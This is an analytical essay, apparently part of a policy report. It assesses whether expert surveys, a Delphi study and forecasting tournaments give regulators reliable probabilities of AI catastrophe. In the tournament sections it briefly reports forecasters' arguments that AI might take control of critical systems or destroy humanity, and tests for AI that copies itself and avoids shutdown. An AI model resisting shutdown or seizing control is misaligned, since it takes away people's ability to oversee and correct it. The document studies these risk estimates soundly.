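Expert judgment on ice sheets has been less well received. Scientists generally understand how ice melts and flows, but they disagree about whether tall cliffs at the edge of Antarctica could collapse one after another, which would make the sea rise much faster. In a 2019 study led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. For a world 5°C warmer, their combined median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

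The UN climate panel left that study out of the main projections in its 2021 report, which gave a likely total sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It used the experts' estimates, together with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, in a separate "low confidence" projection, and warned that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres. The panel advises governments and doesn't make rules, but a regulator could similarly use a weakly supported probability to prepare for a bad outcome without adopting it as the best estimate.

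### How AI compares

Rarity alone hasn't stopped regulators from relying on expert probabilities. The Yucca Mountain panel's mean probability of magma entering the waste repository comes to about 0.015% over 10,000 years, some 25 times smaller than the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Neither kind of event had been observed when the estimates were made. Wide disagreement among experts hasn't stopped regulators either. The volcanologists' means differed by a factor of 20, while the medians of the two groups in the AI tournament differed by a factor of eight, though individual forecasters within those groups could be much further apart.

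The volcanologists did share a physical theory. They all accepted the same basic calculation but disagreed about its inputs, so the analysts could trace Duffield's low answer to particular assumptions. AI researchers have no accepted way to calculate the probability of human extinction from a model's abilities. If one says 1% and another says 20%, they may disagree about how capable AI will become, how it will behave or how well governments will respond, and the percentages don't show which.

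The older cases also had more related data. Geologists had been studying volcanism around Yucca Mountain for the Department since 1979, and EPA's experts could draw on long-term studies of people as well as laboratory research. AI has related evidence too, such as tests of current models, but experts disagree about how much it reveals about far more capable systems.

Volcanic fields also change much more slowly than AI. In *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, Perry, Cogbill and colleagues return to the Yucca Mountain estimate with ten more years of evidence about the same volcanic field. Ten years of evidence about AI would cover many generations of systems, some of them built in quite different ways. Forecasts don't affect where magma rises, but a high probability of AI catastrophe could make the catastrophe less likely by persuading governments to restrict AI.

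Colson and Cooke (2018) suggest in *Expert Elicitation* how to tell whether a question suits expert judgment. How poisonous a new substance is to humans is a suitable question, because researchers could measure this in theory, though not in practice, and may have results from other organisms to start from. Experts have no relevant measurements for a question about the behavior of a god, so it is unsuitable. Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist if the outcome depends heavily on how people behave. This is a serious problem for a figure such as Hinton's 10–20%, which depends on what companies and governments do over the next thirty years. The ice-sheet study avoided much of the problem by telling the experts how much warming to assume, and an AI study could likewise specify which systems exist and what safeguards are in place.

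Both American studies also left out questions they lacked the evidence to answer. EPA's consultants dropped one about which kinds of fine particle are most harmful, because specialists said there was too little research for a meaningful answer. The Yucca Mountain panel discussed the next million years but made no formal estimates beyond 10,000 years. A regulator could follow these precedents by rejecting a probability of extinction by 2100 for lack of related evidence, while accepting experts' probabilities on narrower questions, such as whether a particular model would enable someone to carry out a major cyberattack.

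## Do surveys of AI researchers meet the conditions?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyses the best-known survey of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts collected the answers in October 2023, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper two years later. The 2,778 respondents spent about 16 minutes on the survey, which covered human extinction among other topics, whereas each volcanologist in the Yucca Mountain study was interviewed for two days.

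*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, falls between those two in size and effort. It surveyed 272 specialists up to three times about 24 kinds of AI risk. Other recent surveys ask about policy rather than probability. In one, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

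### How AI Impacts ran its survey

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work, and 15% of the remaining 18,459 people replied.

The team worried that the people most afraid of AI would be the most likely to reply, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". To test whether payment would increase the response rate, the team offered one pilot group $50 each, or a donation to charity, and another group nothing. The first group replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders.

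Before the launch, the team tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and published its analysis plan. Software gave each respondent a random selection of questions, which kept the survey short and let the team compare different wordings of the same question. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years. The others received a different version, as the survey's leader, Katja Grace, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but some people have assumed that they refused to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

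### What the researchers answered

Nearly every respondent answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist one day. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three later questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

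| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

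The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The mean was 9% for extremely bad effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the researchers' mean for the general extinction question was 16.2%. In that study, the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of around 50% to a similar question.

The survey question covered both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, but newspapers reported these results as a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how the respondents divided their 5% between the two. Some respondents wrote in disasters other than extinction, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

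Two of the medians are also inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But the median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and some of the gap could be chance. Many people choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. One possible explanation is that a disaster seems more likely when the question names a cause.

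Wording had a much larger effect on the answers about timing. The team asked half the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. Both sets of answers describe the same curve, so they should roughly agree. But the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

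The gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs was even bigger. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every job only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues accept that effects like these count against the accuracy of even the combined answers.

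The 5% may depend on the format of the question. In an experiment from the 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that AI researchers who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher numbers than the rest. The first point is a good reason to doubt that 5% is just a clumsy way of writing "almost zero". But it doesn't show which format gets closer to what people believe after some practice with small probabilities, and the survey gave them no practice.

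The answers are also three years old, and opinions in this field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier. Opinions about the danger have been steadier. The median probability of extremely bad effects has been 5% in every survey since 2016, though the share of people giving 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a forum discussion titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). They don't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

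### The 85% who didn't reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections from several people in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question about long-run effects does include that assumption, but the wording of the three extinction questions does not.

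Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. Others questioned the survey's funding, some of which came from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please a funder. The team spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias.

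More seriously, the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers. She suspects that people with fewer emails to answer, especially junior researchers, were more likely to reply.

AI Impacts checked this by looking up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Mitchell was right about seniority, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as invited researchers overall. But this made little difference to the results. Of the respondents with that many citations, 59% gave extremely bad effects at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Women, people working in industry and people in Asia were also underrepresented. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave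 a higher median probability of extinction (10%) than those who had studied in Europe or North America (5%), so more replies from Asia might have raised the overall figure.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI before. They probably didn't join the survey out of fear, yet their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so worried activists are unlikely to have produced the result. This is much weaker evidence about the effect of losing people like Dietterich, who stay away because they think the questions are misguided. If many such people are missing, the median could be too high even though few activists took part. The median could also be too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys like this may attract too many researchers who are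 optimistic about the field's potential.

AI Impacts also defends its 15% response rate. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. So 15% is respectable for a survey of this kind, but that doesn't make it high enough to show what the whole field thinks.

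The 58% of respondents who gave extremely bad effects at least a 5% chance make up only about 9% of everyone the team reached. The true share among everyone reached could be anywhere from 9%, if all the non-respondents would have given less than 5%, to 94%, if they would all have given 5% or more. With a response rate of 80%, the threshold in OMB's survey standards, the same answers would have put the share between 46% and 66%.

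The extremes assume that all the non-respondents think alike, which is very unlikely. It is more useful to suppose that some stayed away because they think the danger is below 5%, while the rest would have answered much as the respondents did. The headline median would then fall below 5% if these skeptics made up about 16% of the non-respondents.

Grace mentions a small informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't take part because of their opinions, and thinks even that is too high. At 10%, the median would still be 5%. In 2024 the team gave people a link for explaining why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two of them (17%) objected to what such research might lead to. That is just above the share at which the median would change, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to settle the question. Correcting for non-response would probably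 leave the median at 5%, but not by a wide margin.

### A panel of 272 specialists

Saeri and colleagues ran the newer study using the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Their list of 24 risks came from an earlier review of AI risk research and includes fraud, job losses and environmental harm as well as weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

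The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. This has an advantage over asking for a single figure, because very unsure experts can spread their points widely. The experts divided the points once assuming that the world carries on as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions.

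In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments explaining them and an AI-written summary of those comments. They could then change their own answers. The questionnaire was already filled in with their previous answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues don't describe how much the answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the experts considered the opposing arguments and kept their views or clicked through the survey without considering them.

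Assuming the world carries on as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Deliberate use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons came next, at 21.0%. Assuming precautions are taken, both probabilities fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

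These percentages look much more alarming than the survey's 5%, but the two results don't conflict, because the threshold here is far lower. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, or about 1 in 8,000 people worldwide, or if it involved more than $100 billion in financial losses. It also counted if it reached a similar level on any of several scales for less tangible harm, such as a global loss of privacy or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

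The harms on the scale aren't equally bad or equally likely either. Someone rating cyberattacks might think mainly of money, while someone rating weapons might think of deaths, and both would put their points in the same box. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

It is also unclear whether "catastrophic" means one disaster or many smaller losses added together. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than that every year. One panel member, writing about discrimination by AI systems, predicted that it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion a year even with precautions. Over five years that would add up to $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe, without any single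 event that most people would call catastrophic. Another participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without AI. The EPA task force's clairvoyant would have to ask both questions, because neither is resolved in the published scale.

Saeri and colleagues explain that they use the 10% line only to compare the risks, and that small changes to the scale could push a risk above or below it. But they also conclude that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable under most frameworks for managing risk. This conclusion treats 10% as a measurement of the danger, which they warn against.

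### Adding up the 24 risks

The panel's answers also need to make sense together. Suppose the 24 risks were independent, so that one catastrophe made no other more or less likely. Taking the lowest figures that fit the results, 18 of the risks have a 10% chance and the other six have a 5% chance. The chance of escaping all of them is then 0.90 multiplied by itself 18 times, times 0.95 multiplied by itself six times:

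0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.15 × 0.74 ≈ 0.11

This leaves an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Even with precautions, the same method gives about 80%.

The risks overlap a great deal. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If companies had released the system too early to beat their rivals, the same disaster could also count under "competitive dynamics", a third item on the list. If every risk overlapped completely with the largest one, the combined probability would be 21.5%. The panel's averages are consistent with any combined probability from 21.5% to 100%, and the published results don't narrow that range. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they didn't assess the combined probability.

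A government would want to know that total. It might respond to a 20% chance of catastrophe with better monitoring and emergency plans, but at 89% it would surely consider stopping some AI development. The finding that 18 risks reach 10% is consistent with both totals.

The analysts could have checked this with the experts. On average, each expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks. An expert who gave each of eight risks a 10% chance would imply a 57% chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks were independent. An interviewer could have shown the expert this figure and asked whether it seemed right. An expert who found it absurd would have had to lower some of the answers or explain how the risks overlapped. The format may also have pushed the numbers up, because people dividing 100 points among five boxes may not like to leave the last box empty.

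### Verdicts

| Condition | AI Impacts survey | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Not met (1 of 4) | Partly met (2 of 4) |
| Transparency | Partly met (3 of 4) | Partly met (3 of 4) |
| Peer review | Partly met (2 of 4) | Not met (0 of 4) |
| Representativeness | Partly met (3 of 4) | Partly met (2 of 4) |

On elicitation, both teams wrote and tested their questions in advance, but neither defined the event well enough. The survey asks about "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" without giving a clear threshold, and only one of its three extinction questions has a date. The Delphi study gives a date, but its threshold is also unclear. Neither team trained participants to judge probabilities or gave them a balanced set of evidence beforehand, though the Delphi experts did read one another's comments. The Delphi study meets a second condition because its experts could revise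 their answers. In the survey, about 200 people gave impossible answers to the timing questions, with probabilities that fell for later years. The team deleted those answers instead of asking the people to correct them.

Both surveys do best on transparency. AI Impacts has published its questions and the anonymous answers, and its paper compares the answers of academics with those of people in industry. But it didn't ask everyone for reasons, so nobody can find out why one researcher wrote 1% and another wrote 50%. Saeri and colleagues have also put their data online, along with totals by type of employer and a selection of the experts' comments. Their survey comes closer to giving reasons but still doesn't meet that requirement, because comments were optional and the published ones aren't linked to the probabilities they supported.

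The survey's numbers circulated for about 21 months before the journal published them. AI Impacts replies that the same journal had already published the almost identical 2016 survey, so referees had in effect approved the method. The version a regulator would cite today went through independent review, so it meets two items. It does not meet the other two because the referees' reports aren't public.

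The referees missed at least one contradiction. An appendix to the paper reports that 71% of the respondents who had thought a lot about AI's social effects gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but it reports a median of 5% for what appears to be the same group. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%. The headline results don't depend on this, but a regulator's critics would find this sort of mistake.

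Saeri and colleagues mention no outside peer review. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reviewed the study's design, but it wasn't an independent reviewer, because it paid for the study and two of its employees are among the paper's 188 authors. Many of the other authors were on the panel, which makes it harder to find specialists who had no part in the work.

On representativeness, both teams published their criteria for choosing people. AI Impacts invited everyone who met its criteria, whatever their views, and compared respondents with non-respondents. It fails one item because it consulted only people who publish at general AI venues. Mitchell points out that it left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. It also didn't seek out specialists in security, politics or forecasting.

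The Delphi panel covers more disciplines, including law, policy and risk management, but probably a narrower range of opinion. Almost everyone on it had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think the risks are exaggerated rarely choose to work on them. The team recruited 163 experts through 826 direct invitations. The other 109, or 40% of the panel, apparently came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, so nobody knows how many people saw the call and didn't respond. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. They don't report whether the 58 who dropped out had given different answers from those who stayed.

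## Do forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels meet the conditions?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave participants months to defend their forecasts to people who disagreed, which survey respondents never have to do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of superforecasting research, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. The institute now also runs a standing panel that answers new questions every month.

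In an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasts in a randomized trial. They also contacted university departments, AI labs and organizations working on existential risk, and gave places to the applicants with the most expertise. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI.

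### How the tournament worked

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined teams debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. In a fourth stage, participants could revise their forecasts one last time. Each team also summarized its members' arguments, and the organizers paid bonuses for reasons that persuaded other people.

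Paying for accuracy was harder. Forecasters can't be paid if humanity goes extinct, and if it survives, they have to wait until 2100. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers.

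Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters by how well they predict the forecasts of a careful, well-informed group. The idea is that their best strategy is to work out what the evidence supports, because the group will probably reach the same conclusion. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group.

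Nobody can run that test on extinction. The method also has an obvious weakness, because it rewards knowing what other people believe. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put the risk at 20% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5%. The forecaster earns the money by predicting 0.5%, and the payment doesn't depend on their own estimate. If everyone in a group makes the same mistake, they can predict one another perfectly and all be wrong. The published medians come from people's own probabilities, so the payments affected the medians only indirectly.

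In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also thought the risk was lower. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though this group included only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, thinks this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if people who predict others' forecasts well also make more accurate long-range forecasts. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another. They belong to a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts together.

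### What the forecasters said

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They counted a world with fewer than 5,000 people left as extinction. The table gives the median probability that AI will cause each.

| Event caused by AI | By when | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
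| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Saeri and colleagues quote only one of these columns in their Delphi study. They write that the tournament's forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that figure is the median of 29 AI experts and leaves out the 88 superforecasters who answered the same question.

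Answers varied far more within each group than between the two groups' medians. The organizers posted the individual answers online, and the superforecasters' highest probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. The Yucca Mountain volcanologists' estimates, by comparison, differed by a factor of 20. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, which, taken literally, means that no evidence could change their answer. They may only have been rounding, but an interviewer following EPA's phases would have asked them whether they were.

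The teams' written summaries explain much of the disagreement. Forecasters with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to regulate AI. Forecasters with high estimates replied that AI might need to succeed only once, and that companies would give AI control of critical systems because it would run them more efficiently.

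The teams' disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive explains little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers told participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because not everyone took this survey.) The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it.

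The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Superforecasters put extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A regulator deciding which danger to study first could use that ranking without settling whether the AI extinction risk is 0.38% or 3%.

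### Why so few people changed their minds

The two sides argued for about four months, with money on offer for persuading others, but hardly changed their views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's article in the International Journal of Forecasting, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if participants mainly looked for support for what they already believed when any embarrassing result was far off. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

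In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants blame the format. One recalls waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the details by the time they arrived. Another wanted video calls. A third commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the arguments may have had no expert to make them.

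The Forecasting Research Institute tested some of these explanations in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, and had them study the question together for eight weeks, with video calls. The institute reports that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Lohn cites the two groups' opening answers, 0.1% and 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to the arguments they had heard.

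The skeptics and the concerned group estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.

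The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, and if there was none by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried. Yet the organizers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A regulator who postpones a decision until the evidence brings the experts together will probably have to wait beyond 2030.

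### A standing panel of experts

With the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, the institute replaced the long debates with monthly questionnaires. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers compiled lists of leading computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, and let invitees recommend others. In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the paper, had argued a year earlier that extinction forecasts were too unreliable to guide policy.

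About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the organizers' expanded lists took part, ranging from 3.5% in industry to 11% among policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with the people they had originally set out to recruit. They found ties to effective altruism among 28% of respondents, against 14% of the target group. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the target group.

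They then weighted the answers to adjust for over- and underrepresented groups, which barely changed the results. This is reassuring, but weighting can correct only for what the organizers measured, such as age, employer and education. It can't make up for the absence of people like Dietterich, who turned down AI Impacts' survey because of its questions.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents spent on theirs. Panelists see background information and past data before they answer, and they write down their reasons. The organizers tie some of the pay to accuracy, which they can do because many of the questions will be settled within a few years.

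Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and covered catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) again defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%.

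Unlike a single percentage, this format shows how much of the risk the experts attribute to rapid progress. But to calculate the panel's overall probability of catastrophe from these two figures, a regulator would also need the risk under moderate progress and the probability of each of the three scenarios.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first report, published in November 2025, seemed to supply those probabilities. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one. Weighting the wave 9 answers by these probabilities would give an overall risk of 4% to 8%, depending on the figure for moderate progress.

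But the experts had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, so their answers weren't those probabilities. A panelist who felt sure that 25% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and 75% would choose "moderate" should have answered 25% for "rapid", despite giving it no chance of being the most popular choice.

Readers on an online forum spotted the mistake, and the institute changed the wording within about two weeks of publication. The institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many respondents probably misread the question too, because it was long and complicated. If so, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions, and rewording the description of the result cannot fix it. The critique recommends asking for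 the probability directly.

The institute maintained that the error didn't affect the report's major findings. That is fair for the forecasts of electricity use and investment, which came from other questions, but less fair for the report's claim that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, which was based partly on the 23%.

A later question about votes was clearer. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This figure is a probability, but it is still about what panelists will say.

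### Why the Delphi study's numbers are higher

Wave 9 also included a smaller kind of disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event did happen, there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. For the experts, this implies a probability by 2031 of about

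0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

or 16%. (This is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median of the combined forecast.)

The Delphi panel's average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 was 21.5%. That figure covers only one of the panel's 24 risks, over a slightly shorter period, and uses a threshold of 1 million deaths instead of 50. A disaster that kills a million people also kills 50, so based on the death thresholds alone, the Delphi figure should be much lower than the other estimate.

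Part of the explanation is that the Delphi threshold is higher in only some respects. The financial threshold is about $100 billion in both studies, and the Delphi experts could also count less tangible harms.

The Delphi study also left it unclear whether to add up smaller losses, whereas the wave 9 question was about an event. This could greatly affect whether financial losses count as a catastrophe. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, wave 9's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that rate, losses reported to the FBI alone would total more than $100 billion by 2029. A Delphi expert who added up the annual losses and attributed most of the crime to AI could call this a catastrophe.

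The Delphi figure is also a mean, whereas the panel's figures are medians. If five experts say 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 20%. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was nearly twice the median for extremely bad effects and more than three times the median for extinction or similar disempowerment. If the Delphi answers were as skewed as the survey's, their median would be between 7% and 12%. Saeri and colleagues have posted their data, so anyone can calculate the actual median.

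Finally, the Delphi panel's 21.5% assumes that nobody takes extra precautions. With extra precautions, its figure was about 12%. The wave 9 experts could assume whatever precautions they thought likely. These differences could easily account for the whole gap, so the two results neither contradict nor confirm each other. To use one as a check on the other, a regulator would have to put the same question to both panels and combine the answers in the same way.

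### Verdicts

The table covers the tournament and the standing panel. It leaves out the 2023 follow-up because the institute chose the 22 participants for their disagreement and wasn't trying to estimate the risk.

| Condition | Persuasion Tournament | Standing panel |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Partly met (3 of 4) | Partly met (2 of 4) |
| Transparency | Partly met (3 of 4) | Partly met (3 of 4) |
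| Peer review | Partly met (3 of 4) | Not met (0 of 4) |
| Representativeness | Partly met (3 of 4) | Met (4 of 4) |

On elicitation, both exercises define the main event by a number of deaths or survivors and a date, which neither survey of AI researchers did. The tournament also trained its participants, exposed them to opposing arguments and let them revise their answers, but its background material included earlier experts' estimates where these existed, which may have influenced the answers. The standing panel gets credit for revision because the institute asks the same people some questions again, as it did in spring 2026 with one about AI's overall impact. However, Murphy and colleagues describe no training in probability. Neither exercise gets credit for testing its questions in advance, since the organizers' accounts mention no trial run. A trial might well have exposed the problem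 with the question about votes.

The tournament's organizers published a 754-page report, each participant's forecasts and the teams' reasons. They reported how many experts came from each field but not how many worked at AI companies, so readers can't check whether people with money at stake answered differently. For the standing panel, Murphy and colleagues report how many panelists work in industry and at the leading labs, and the institute explains why some people gave high answers and others low ones. But its reports give medians and ranges for each group instead of each person's answer.

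Murphy and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and Craig Falls as the panel's supporters. The institute discloses that Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 follow-up and that Open Philanthropy staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Hadshar reports that the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organizers kept questions about engineered and natural pathogens out of the main event and asked them in a separate survey afterwards. That didn't affect the AI questions, but a regulator comparing AI risk with pandemic risk should know that the two sets of estimates came from different procedures.

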